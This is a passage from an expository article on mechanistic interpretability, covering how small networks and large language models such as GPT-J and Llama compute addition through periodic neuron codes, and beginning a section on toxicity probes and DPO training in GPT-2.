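If cos u is negative, the neurons compute ReLU(−cos θ) instead. This is the same curve shifted by half a turn, which leaves cos 2θ unchanged, so the integral is the same. The pizza formula therefore contains |cos u| rather than cos u.

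Very few neurons are needed if the phases are evenly spaced. Here are five, for an input with s = 0 and the correct answer c = 0:

| Phase φ | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, ReLU(cos φ) | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Output weight, cos 2φ | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Product | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The products add up to 0.5. Multiplying by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, gives 0.63, about 6% below 2/3.

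Splitting ReLU in two shows where the doubling comes from:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The linear half contributes ½ ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ over the full circle, which is zero because cosines of different frequencies are orthogonal. The absolute-value half contributes ½ ∫ |cos θ| cos 2θ dθ, which is 2/3. The absolute value makes each negative half-wave positive, so |cos θ| repeats twice per turn and contains a wave at double the frequency. The output weights, with their doubled phases, keep that wave and cancel the rest.

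One frequency can't reliably identify the answer. At frequency 12, increasing c by 5 changes the angle by 60/59 of a circle, so the wrong answer a + b + 5 gets a cosine of 0.99, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At the other three frequencies, the wrong answer gets −0.99, 0.19 and 0.66. If all four frequencies had equal weight, its average cosine would be 0.21, well below the correct answer's average of 1.

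### Compression as a measure of explanation

There are only 3,481 input pairs, so running the model on all of them is enough to confirm that the MLP doubles the angle. This check doesn't show how the weights do it, because any weights that doubled the angle would pass. Yip and colleagues therefore applied a standard that Gross and colleagues had proposed in 2024, under which an explanation is better the less computation is needed to verify the model's behaviour using it. Running an MLP on n inputs takes a number of steps proportional to n times the number of parameters. Yip and colleagues aimed for a number of steps proportional to the number of parameters plus n, which rules out running the layer on every pair.

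The integral makes it possible to bound the error for every a, b and c at once. Each neuron corresponds to a rectangle in an approximation of the integral. The neuron's weight sets the rectangle's width, and its phase sets where the curve is sampled. For the absolute-value half, without its factor of ½, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so a rectangle's error is at most twice the distance from the sampled phase, integrated across the rectangle's width. Adding these errors over all the neurons, plus a correction for output phases that are not exactly 2φ, gives the bound.

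| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running all inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Both rows are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be worthless. The bounds are below 1, and calculating them uses only the regularities in the explanation. The calculation would have failed if the phases had been bunched together or the output phases had not been doubled. The bound is therefore stronger evidence than a check of every input, which can't fail in that way.

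The bound is loose, at 11 to 16 times the actual error. It assumes that every rectangle errs in the same direction, but in the model the errors from crowded and sparse stretches of the circle partly cancel. Yip and colleagues say that they don't fully understand how the network achieves its accuracy. In their figures for frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as uneven as random phases would be. The average gap implies about 116 neurons, and 116 random phases with equal weights would typically give a relative error of around 0.3, not 0.05. So the weights and phases must compensate for each other in a way that the account doesn't describe.

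The guarantee also leaves out the linear half of ReLU, the biases and the skip connection. It limits the error of the integral for one frequency, which does not prove that the model gives the right answer the highest score.

To see whether the main model was typical, the researchers trained 150 more from different random seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. The researchers analyzed only the 100 further. In 78 of these, the doubled-phase rule held with an R² above 0.9 at every main frequency. The 100 models gave 358 combinations of model and frequency, and in 295 of them the actual errors were all below 0.1. For those 295, the median guaranteed limit on the error was slightly less than half of what one would get by assuming that the integral was zero. The account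 therefore describes most models trained this way, but a third were excluded at the first step, and nobody has worked out what their mismatched neurons do.

### The repair for opposite numbers

The pizza algorithm loses the angle when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre, where every line meets. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 12 two numbers that differ by 27 are nearly opposite, and |cos u| is only 0.03. The other frequencies help, because |cos u| for the same pair is 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98 at those frequencies.

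The model has another remedy, which Yip and colleagues noticed because the scores of their pizza model fitted the clock formula (R² of 0.98) better than the pizza formula (0.86). When they counted only what came through the absolute-value half of ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula. Something in the linear half was therefore making the full scores fit the clock formula.

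The cause was a small second frequency in each neuron's input, nearly always double the first, with phase 2φ + π. Its part of the preactivation is −cos(2u) cos(2s + 2φ). This wave already has the frequency that the output weights pick out, so it needs no doubling and the linear half can pass it on. Averaged over the phases, it adds a term proportional to

−cos(2u) cos(k(a + b − c))

For opposite numbers cos 2u is −1, so the term is positive and largest exactly where the main one vanishes. As an illustration, suppose that the repair is a quarter as strong as the main term:

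| Position of a and b on the circle | Same point | Quarter turn apart | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term, \|cos u\| | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Repair, −¼ cos 2u | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The total depends much less on the difference between a and b, which is how the clock formula behaves.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen these doubled frequencies as "accompanying pizzas" in the embedding, and their formula for the contribution is the same. They thought it played little part in the final predictions because the accompanying circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, but a correction can matter even if it can't do the task alone. Across the 151 models, the doubled frequency was the second largest in about 84% of neurons. A description that kept only each neuron's main frequency would have accounted for over 96% of most preactivations but predicted the wrong pattern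 of scores.

### What later work adds

The clearest independent support comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on p = 23, and found that each neuron again had one frequency and a doubled output phase, with phases spread around the circle. They then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. The network still got every answer right with |x|, x² or x⁴, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. The integral account predicts this, because |cos θ| and cos²θ contain a wave at double the frequency, whereas cos θ and cos³θ contain only the first and third multiples.

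He and colleagues also analyzed a network that uses every frequency equally and squares its preactivations. Its scores peak at a + b, with two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The false peaks come from the same factor that weakens the pizza algorithm for opposite numbers, which is cos²u in this version. The correct answer still has the highest score, and the softmax gives it a larger share of the probability as the weights grow.

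The shape of the waves is less settled than the phase rule. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks on p = 97 with separate input weights for a and b, and the weights formed near-binary square waves instead of cosines. A neuron with square-wave weights and no bias is in effect an AND gate, active only if a and b both fall in its half of the circle. The output phase equalled the sum of the two input phases, which is 2φ if both inputs share the phase φ. Averaging over the phases therefore still gives a multiple of cos(k(a + b − c)), although the function being integrated is different.

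Most of Yip and colleagues' neurons had over 96% of their variance at their main frequency, too much for a square wave, which has only 81%. In ReLU networks, He and colleagues also found cosines, so the activation function alone doesn't determine the shape. Swaroop used less training data than they did and trained separate weights for the two inputs, but no one has shown which difference matters.

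Swaroop also trained a network with 30% of its labels randomised, which got only 0.4% of new pairs right. Replacing its weights with ideal waves, using the frequencies and phases measured from those weights, raised accuracy to 95.8%. The same procedure on random weights gave about 1%, so the information was in the trained weights. The result also shows a risk in tests that replace a neuron with a fitted function. The idealised network was far more accurate than the real one, so its accuracy can't show that the real one computes the same thing.

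Tanh, an S-shaped activation function with no even part, also fits the account. Swaroop's tanh networks learned the task, but their phases followed the sum rule only up to half a turn, and the idealised version scored 0.8%. The networks seem to use some other method.

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, studied how many neurons the task requires. If the activation function is a sine, two neurons are enough for any fixed number of summands, because they can output the sine and cosine of the total angle. For ReLU, they prove that adding m numbers modulo p takes at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons. This bound is negative when m = 2, so it gives no useful limit for the case that Yip and colleagues studied. The result is consistent with the idea that ReLU networks use their neurons to approximate a periodic function, but it concerns only what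 networks can represent, not what they learn.

Two further results address why training produces this arrangement. He and colleagues show that, with small initial weights and a squared activation, each frequency in a neuron grows at its own rate. A frequency grows fastest if its initial weights are large and its output phase starts near 2φ. Growth accelerates, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron. They call this a lottery because the random initial weights determine which frequency wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the statistics of the training examples instead of assuming Fourier features. For a fixed a, raising b by 1 raises the answer by 1, so these statistics are cyclic shifts, and Fourier waves are the patterns that a shift changes only in phase. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks all weights, then removes neurons that grow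 too slowly.

In Wang and colleagues' equations, growth depends on the squared term of the activation function near zero. This agrees with He and colleagues' swapping experiment, but it means the theory doesn't apply directly to ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Both accounts support the integral by explaining the phase rule it relies on, but neither explains the accuracy that the uneven phases leave unaccounted for.

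The timing supports Swaroop's view that grokking refines a structure already present. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that Nanda and colleagues found that the components behind generalisation form before performance on new examples suddenly improves. Swaroop took clean-label models that had only just memorised their training data and got no new pair right, and extracted idealised networks from them with about 85% accuracy.

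### Why this layer could be explained

This analysis works in large part because the setting is simple. The MLP is the only nonlinear step, and little information bypasses it. The network does a single task, so its neurons don't also process unrelated features. A known formula gives the correct answer, and there are few enough possible inputs that researchers can check every approximation on all of them.

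Most importantly, the neurons for one frequency differ only in scale and phase. Yip and colleagues could replace a sum over a hundred neurons with an integral only because one number, φ, orders those neurons and their contributions change smoothly with it. Neurons with unrelated read directions have no such order, so their sum can't be simplified this way. Even here, the analysis took a lot of labour and mathematical exploration, and they think any practical use would need automated tools.

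The researchers also knew that Fourier waves were the right coordinates for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much this knowledge matters, using a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication mod 113. Earlier studies had found that such models use all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. But if p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of a single number mod p, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Mod 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the embedding used only a few frequencies, the neurons formed clean groups, and the model was found to be adding exponents. Large language models also store numbers in periodic codes, but researchers aren't given the right arrangement in advance.

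## Addition in large language models: from number codes to named neurons

Three groups have traced addition in general-purpose language models to individual neurons, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models represent numbers on a helix and add by rotating it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic rather than a single algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that add angles and work for months and hours as well as plain numbers. The groups studied nearly the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and several Llama 3 models), so their accounts should be compatible if all of them are right. These models read any number up to a few hundred as one token, so they don't have to add digit by digit.

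### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line with the number. They combined the two findings in one formula for the activation at the token of a number a:

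h_a = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the bracket holds nine values. C is a fitted matrix that gives each value a direction in the residual stream. The result is like an ordinary helix, which traces a circle while moving along a line, except that four circles, one for each period, share the line.

The Fourier transform alone is weak evidence for the periods 2 and 100. The peak at 2 disappears if the sample contains 361 numbers instead of 360, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people count in tens. Patching gives better evidence. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that token with a reconstruction of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table shows the rise for each reconstruction at its best layer.

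| Patched in at the first number | Rise in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix does better than the first nine principal components on addition, so it comes closer to what the model uses for that task. Its linear component contributes little. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the principal components did better, so the number code contains something that the helix formula leaves out.

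Kantamneni and Tegmark think GPT-J uses circles as well as a straight number line because the line is too noisy for accurate addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number codes with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers along it. This got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Over the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6 per number, and two such errors combine to 2.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the total lands within half a unit of the right answer only about 18% of the time. On the circle with period 2, neighbouring numbers lie on opposite sides, so a small error can't turn an odd number into an even one.

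### Building the sum and reading it out

The model forms its answer at the last token, the equals sign. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for a and b to this token. The MLP layers then do most of the computation. Patching eleven MLP layers (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) had 95% of the effect of patching all 28.

The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 look more and more like a helix for a + b, and they influence the answer mostly through later layers. From MLP 19 onwards, the helix fits the outputs less well, but the outputs directly change the scores of the answer tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that MLPs 14 to 18 build the code for the sum and the later MLPs translate it into an answer.

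GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with only 4,587 neurons intact, about 1% of the total, and all others set to their averages. Replacing these neurons' real preactivations with the 27-parameter formulas described earlier kept roughly 75% of the performance. The fitted formulas show the same division in what the layers read. Terms in a and b dominate the fits in layers 14 to 18, and terms in a + b dominate from layer 19 on. The formula also tended to fit better for neurons with a larger effect on the answer.

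Neurons in layers 14 to 18 take waves in a and b as input, and their layers output waves in a + b, but it is unclear how they turn one into the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity behind the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate this computation. Their fits to preactivations could hardly have revealed it, because a preactivation is linear in the residual stream, and any product of waves in a and b has to arise after it, in the activation function.

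GPT-J's neurons have no gates, so they can't multiply two readings directly. They could instead have phases spread around the circle and write at double the phase they read, as Yip and colleagues found in small models. If so, the doubling would appear in GPT-J's weights in layers 14 to 18. This is a conjecture, and a large model may well combine several methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose neurons are gated, the helix for a + b accounted for less of the model's behaviour than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the gates allow other algorithms.

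### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues started with the neurons rather than the number code. They studied all four arithmetic operations with numbers up to 300. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe could read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards, so they concentrated on the MLPs from that layer on. The 200 most influential neurons in each of these MLP layers, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic ability. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

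For every important neuron, they plotted the activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the grids had patterns that a person could name:

| Type of rule | The neuron is active when |
|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 0 after division by 2 |
| Digit pattern | the digits match a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
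| Identical numbers | the two numbers are equal |
| Several results | the result is one of two to four values (division only) |

For "226−68=", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that interval. Other neurons respond to properties of 226 or 68 alone and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer. Many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, but no single neuron picks it out.

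To label neurons automatically, Nikankin and colleagues compared each neuron with each rule. For a rule that covers k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and assigned the rule if it covered at least 60% of them. This gave 91% of the top neurons at least one label.

Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy on prompts that match the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other prompts. Removing the neurons for all the rules that match one prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with other labels. The labels therefore help identify which neurons matter for which problem. But people chose the rule types by looking at the grids, and the researchers acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

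In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the neurons took on their final rules gradually. Removing the neurons that matched a prompt hurt accuracy at every stage tested, so there was no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. However, the earliest checkpoint tested was the first with good arithmetic, so the tests could not show how the ability began.

Naganna and colleagues tested in July 2026 whether such neurons keep their roles when the same problem appears as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three forms. The team then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Copying the same number of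 random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from different activations of one shared circuit, not from separate circuits, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The copied activations come from layers where the model has largely worked out its answer, so the successful transfer mainly shows that the model represents the answer in the same way for all three forms. The original failure could have begun much earlier, when the model interpreted the words or the code.

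The roles were less stable than the set of neurons. For addition, 594 of the 784 shared neurons received a label, and only 53.9% of these had exactly the same rule families in all three forms, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the other three operations, the figure was between 20% and 25%. Partial matches were common, with an average overlap of 0.83 between the labels from any two forms. Most neurons therefore keep part of their role when the wording changes, but the roles are not invariant.

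### One adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The search described earlier, for subspaces that control the answer, pointed to the MLP in layer 18. They found that 28 of its 14,336 neurons wrote strongly into the subspace for the sum. The same procedure gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except for one hours neuron.

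| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

For the last three tasks, the table covers offsets of up to one full cycle, such as 12 months. The neurons also mattered for rephrased questions, including one about when a pregnant woman will give birth. But with these 28 neurons set to zero, the model still answered about half of the questions about hours correctly, so other neurons or layers must also contribute.

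The count of 28 neurons is compatible with the thousands in the other two studies. The experiment that kept only these 28 left all the other layers intact, and those layers were still needed to supply the two numbers and turn the sum into a word or number. Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Nikankin and colleagues, counted neurons across many layers, including all the layers that read out the answer.

The set of 28 probably lacks some neurons with long periods, as noted earlier. Feucht and colleagues chose the threshold by eye.

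### The circle of months is not where the sum happens

Language models represent the months on a circle, with December next to January. To find the month six months after August, Llama could move six steps round this circle and reach February without explicitly dividing by 12. Small networks trained on modular addition use circles in much this way.

The pattern of errors suggests that Llama does something else. On a circle, passing from December to January is a step like any other, but Llama did worse on questions that crossed into a new year. If January is 1, then August is 8, and six months after August gives a total of 8 + 6 = 14. Llama got every question right when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% right when it was higher. Weekdays and hours showed similar gaps.

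Feucht and colleagues patched activations between tasks to see what the model had computed by layer 18. Patching from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem made the model answer 14, and patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made it answer February. Patches from months into addition never produced a month, and they produced the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

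Questions with the same month as their answer but different totals also gave different numbers when patched into addition. For example, two months after January and twelve months after March are both March, but the totals are 3 and 15. On a circle of 12, these totals are the same point, at 90°, while on a circle of 10 they are at 108° and 180°. The model therefore can't have reduced the sum to a position on the circle of months at that stage.

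The probe results agreed with the patching results. At the month token, probes detected the circle throughout the model. At the last token, where the model combines the month with the offset, they detected no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. This is weak evidence by itself, because the probes searched only the top five principal components. Together with the patching results, it makes a good case that Llama first adds in base 10 and later converts the total to a month.

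### Adding 18 and 4 as angles

Probes trained on plain addition detected Fourier features of the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The evidence is clearest for the first four. Longer periods were harder to identify, and Feucht and colleagues chose 50 and 100 partly because they suit a base-10 system.

Take the question what time it will be four hours after 18:00. A number n has the angle 360° × n/T on the circle with period T, and full turns don't count. To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles on each circle:

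| Period | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of 18 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 324° |
| Angle of 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| Angle of 22 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° |

With period 5, for example, 216° + 288° is 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn. These four angles fit 22, but they also fit every number that differs from 22 by a multiple of 20, such as 2 and 42. The circles with periods 50 and 100 can distinguish these numbers.

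The circle with period 20 already determines the other three angles in the table, so the short periods add information only when the code is noisy. The numbers 22 and 23 are only 18° apart with period 20, but 180° apart with period 2. Feucht and colleagues tested this by removing just the two neurons with period 2. The model then moved probability from the right month to its neighbours.

Each of the 28 neurons belongs to a group with one main period, and its write direction lies partly in the plane for that period. For 18 + 4, the write directions in each group, scaled by the neurons' activations, summed to a vector at roughly the right angle. A single neuron's vector can point elsewhere. With period 5, for example, vectors of equal length at 72° and 216° add up to one at 144°, the angle for a remainder of 2, although the first alone would favour numbers with a remainder of 1 and the second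 numbers with a remainder of 3.

Steering confirms that later layers respond to these angles, but the evidence is not very clean. The changes needed ten times the natural radius, and they worked well for most target months on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

### Split and mixed neurons

Llama's neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two readings, the gate and the linear input. Feucht and colleagues plotted these separately and found two kinds of neuron. In a split neuron, one reading depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the offset. For example, in neuron 8887, in the period-5 group, the gate responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the linear input responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In a mixed neuron, each reading depends on both numbers.

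Feucht and colleagues suggest that splitting helps the model combine the two numbers by multiplication, without working out how. Trigonometry supplies a plausible answer. Let A and B be the angles of the two numbers. If a neuron's gate reads cos(A − α) and its linear input reads cos(B − β), their product is

½ cos(A + B − α − β) + ½ cos(A − B − α + β)

The first term is a wave in the sum and the second is a wave in the difference. The model needs only the first. If α is 90° larger and β is 90° smaller in a second neuron, its first term is the same and its second has the opposite sign. Adding the two neurons' outputs therefore leaves only the wave in the sum.

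This is the step missing from Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, at least for a model with gates, but it is an inference from the shape of the activations. Real gates flatten negative readings, so each product needs a partner neuron with both readings reversed. To compute both the cosine and the sine of A + B exactly, this scheme would need eight neurons per period. Llama has six for period 5, and their combined arrow follows the correct angle only roughly.

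In the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons counted as split. The criterion is loose because both of a neuron's readings can favour the same number. Each reading only has to overlap at least 1.5 times as much with one number's subspace as with the other's.

On plain addition, all 28 neurons were mixed. A mixed neuron can still produce the wave in the sum. If both readings contain equal waves in A and B, their product includes cos(A + B − α − β), along with half-strength waves in 2A and 2B. In small networks that square their preactivations, He and colleagues found the same half-height false peaks at 2a and 2b, but the right answer still scored highest. It is not known whether Llama's mixed neurons work this way.

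For plain addition, part of the computation may also happen before layer 18. Just before this MLP, patching could change a or b separately in only about 62% to 64% of cases, compared with more than 93% for the cyclic tasks. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two numbers are already partly combined by then. The explanation of how the sum forms is therefore weakest for plain addition, which has the simplest prompts.

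### Periodic neurons and remainder rules

Some neurons that Nikankin and colleagues would label with a remainder rule are surely what the other two groups call periodic neurons. For period 2 the two labels are equivalent, because a wave that alternates between 1 and −1 marks even and odd numbers. Neuron 1712, one of the two with period 2, is an example of the overlap. Feucht and colleagues describe it as responding only when both numbers are even, which is a rule about two remainders, and it also writes along the period-2 direction of the sum.

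For longer periods, a strict rule and a smooth wave differ. This table compares a rule for numbers that end in 2 with a wave that peaks there:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave with period 10 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 |

The wave explains only 22% of the variance of the strict rule, because a sharp spike also needs waves with shorter periods. For period 5, the figure is 50%. But the labelling procedure looks only at the prompts that activate a neuron most, and on raw activations the wave above would match the rule perfectly. So a label can't show whether the neuron follows a strict rule or a smooth wave.

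The rule names also obscure some of the overlap. Nikankin and colleagues classify remainders after division by 10 or 100 as digit patterns, since a number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10. Comparing only their remainder rules would miss the neurons most like the period-10 group. Naganna and colleagues found that 61% of labels for addition written in symbols were digit patterns or remainders of the result. Some of these do not repeat regularly, because a digit pattern can also fix the hundreds digit.

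The labels can even give the wrong period. For rules about the result, the procedure multiplies the neuron's activation by how strongly its write direction promotes the right answer. If both factors follow the wave in the table, both are negative at 7, so their product is positive and peaks there as well as at 2. The procedure would then report a remainder of 2 after division by 5. This can happen with gated neurons, whose activations are often negative.

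Other neurons don't fit the periodic description. The neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 can't be a pure wave with period 100, which would also peak near 65 and 265. Nikankin and colleagues also matched neurons to divisors such as 7 and 13, which don't belong to a base-10 code. These matches may come from multiplication or division, which the other two groups studied little or not at all.

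The groups also disagree about how the neurons are related. Nikankin and colleagues describe unrelated rules whose small contributions happen to overlap on the right answer. In the angle account, the contributions overlap because the neurons' phases fit together, as with the arrows at 72° and 216°. Each arrow raises the score of the right remainder, 2, by a little and the score of a wrong one by more, so 2 scores highest only when the arrows are added. Someone who examined the neurons one by one could reasonably call this a bag of heuristics. Most likely, many remainder and digit rules belong to periodic groups, while some range rules do something else. This remains an inference until someone labels the 28 neurons with the heuristic procedure and fits phases to the thousands of labelled ones.

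### From the sum to the answer

All three groups found signs that errors arise after the model has formed the sum. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that the cause was not a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute these errors to the readout. Numbers that differ by 10 share the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle with period 100 and the straight line can distinguish them.

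The same arithmetic explains why some answers were 100 too high when Feucht and colleagues patched months into addition. All six of Llama's periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have identical angles on every circle. The months task never needs a hundreds digit, so the patch may carry no information about that digit.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching rule neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The months questions give clearer evidence. Llama answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but patching into addition often revealed the correct sum, 30. Across the questions it got wrong, the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions.

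Nobody has explained how the model converts the total to a month. Feucht and colleagues found that the conversion happens after layer 18 and becomes less reliable as the total grows. Accuracy is 100% for totals up to 12, 68% for totals from 13 to 24, and 31% for larger totals. Llama is also poor at explicit questions such as "What is (a + b) mod 12?", so it probably doesn't use a general method for remainders. It may have learned a separate association for each total, such as 14 with February. That would explain why it makes errors on totals that rarely come up, but Feucht and colleagues did not test this.

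Weekdays are harder still, because it isn't clear which numbers represent them in Llama. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into addition, the results were consistently 4 higher than expected with Monday as 1. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which doesn't match that offset. They have no good explanation for this, although the 28 neurons clearly matter for weekday questions too.

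The 28 neurons were identified in a single model, using questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not try "four months before July" or ask how many months lie between two dates. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must also combine the digits, so even plain addition may work differently in them.

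## Toxicity: a linear probe traced to neurons before and after preference training

Unlike addition, toxicity has no formula that gives the right answer. A researcher can't say exactly how toxic a comment is, or order prompts along an axis and fit a wave to each neuron. Only the probe, the comparison with write directions and the causal tests still apply. But toxicity also allows a useful comparison of the same model before and after training has changed its behaviour.

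The training method here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. It makes y₊ more likely relative to y₋, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model, by minimising

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the frozen copy, σ the logistic function and β a constant.

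### The first account: toxic neurons fall silent

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons. They trained a linear probe to classify 561,808 online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using the final-layer residual stream averaged over each comment's tokens. It was correct on 94% of held-out comments. They then ranked the write directions of all 98,304 neurons by cosine similarity with the probe and kept the top 128. The directions they list as examples promote curse words, insults or sexual terms.

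The probe's 94% accuracy is weak evidence by itself, since a classifier that calls every comment harmless also scores well if toxic comments are rare. Steering gave better evidence. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's continuations averaged 0.453 for toxicity on an automatic scorer. Subtracting a multiple of the probe direction from the final layer lowered this to 0.245, and subtracting the write direction of neuron 770 in layer 19 instead lowered it to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208.

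The model generated its own training data, which consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was the model's ordinary output, and the toxic one was its output when steered by the toxicity probe. The probe therefore helped define the toxicity that DPO trained the model to avoid. This may make the probe's direction look more important than it would if people had written the toxic text.

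After training, every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and this includes the toxic write directions. Yet the toxic neurons were less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues traced this to a shift in the residual stream. Let δ be the difference between the two models' streams just before a toxic neuron's layer. The neuron's read direction k has hardly changed, so its preactivation changes by about k·δ. Suppose that this is −2.5:

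| Preactivation before | Preactivation after | Activation before (GELU) | Activation after (GELU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.95 | −0.15 |
| −2 | −4.5 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The same shift turns the neuron off on a prompt that used to activate it but has almost no effect on a prompt that didn't. In layer 19, the residual streams moved in a consistent direction after training, and neuron 770 was active on fewer of them.

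A probe alone could not have supported this claim. It can show that the toxicity reading fell, but the reading would also fall if training had erased the toxic write directions or rotated them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the neuron's weights and its activations before and after training, which show whether the preactivation is above or below the threshold. Lee and colleagues also showed that the original toxic behaviour can be restored, which fits their view that training leaves the capability in place.

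The shift depends partly on the shape of GELU. In the layers leading up to layer 19, most write directions had moved against δ. Most of these neurons are inactive on a given prompt, so their GELU activations are slightly negative, and a negative activation multiplied by a change against δ gives a contribution along δ. For example, a neuron with an activation of −0.1 whose write direction moves by 0.001 against δ adds 0.0001 along δ, so 10,000 such neurons add 1, whereas with ReLU they would add nothing.

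### Measuring every neuron

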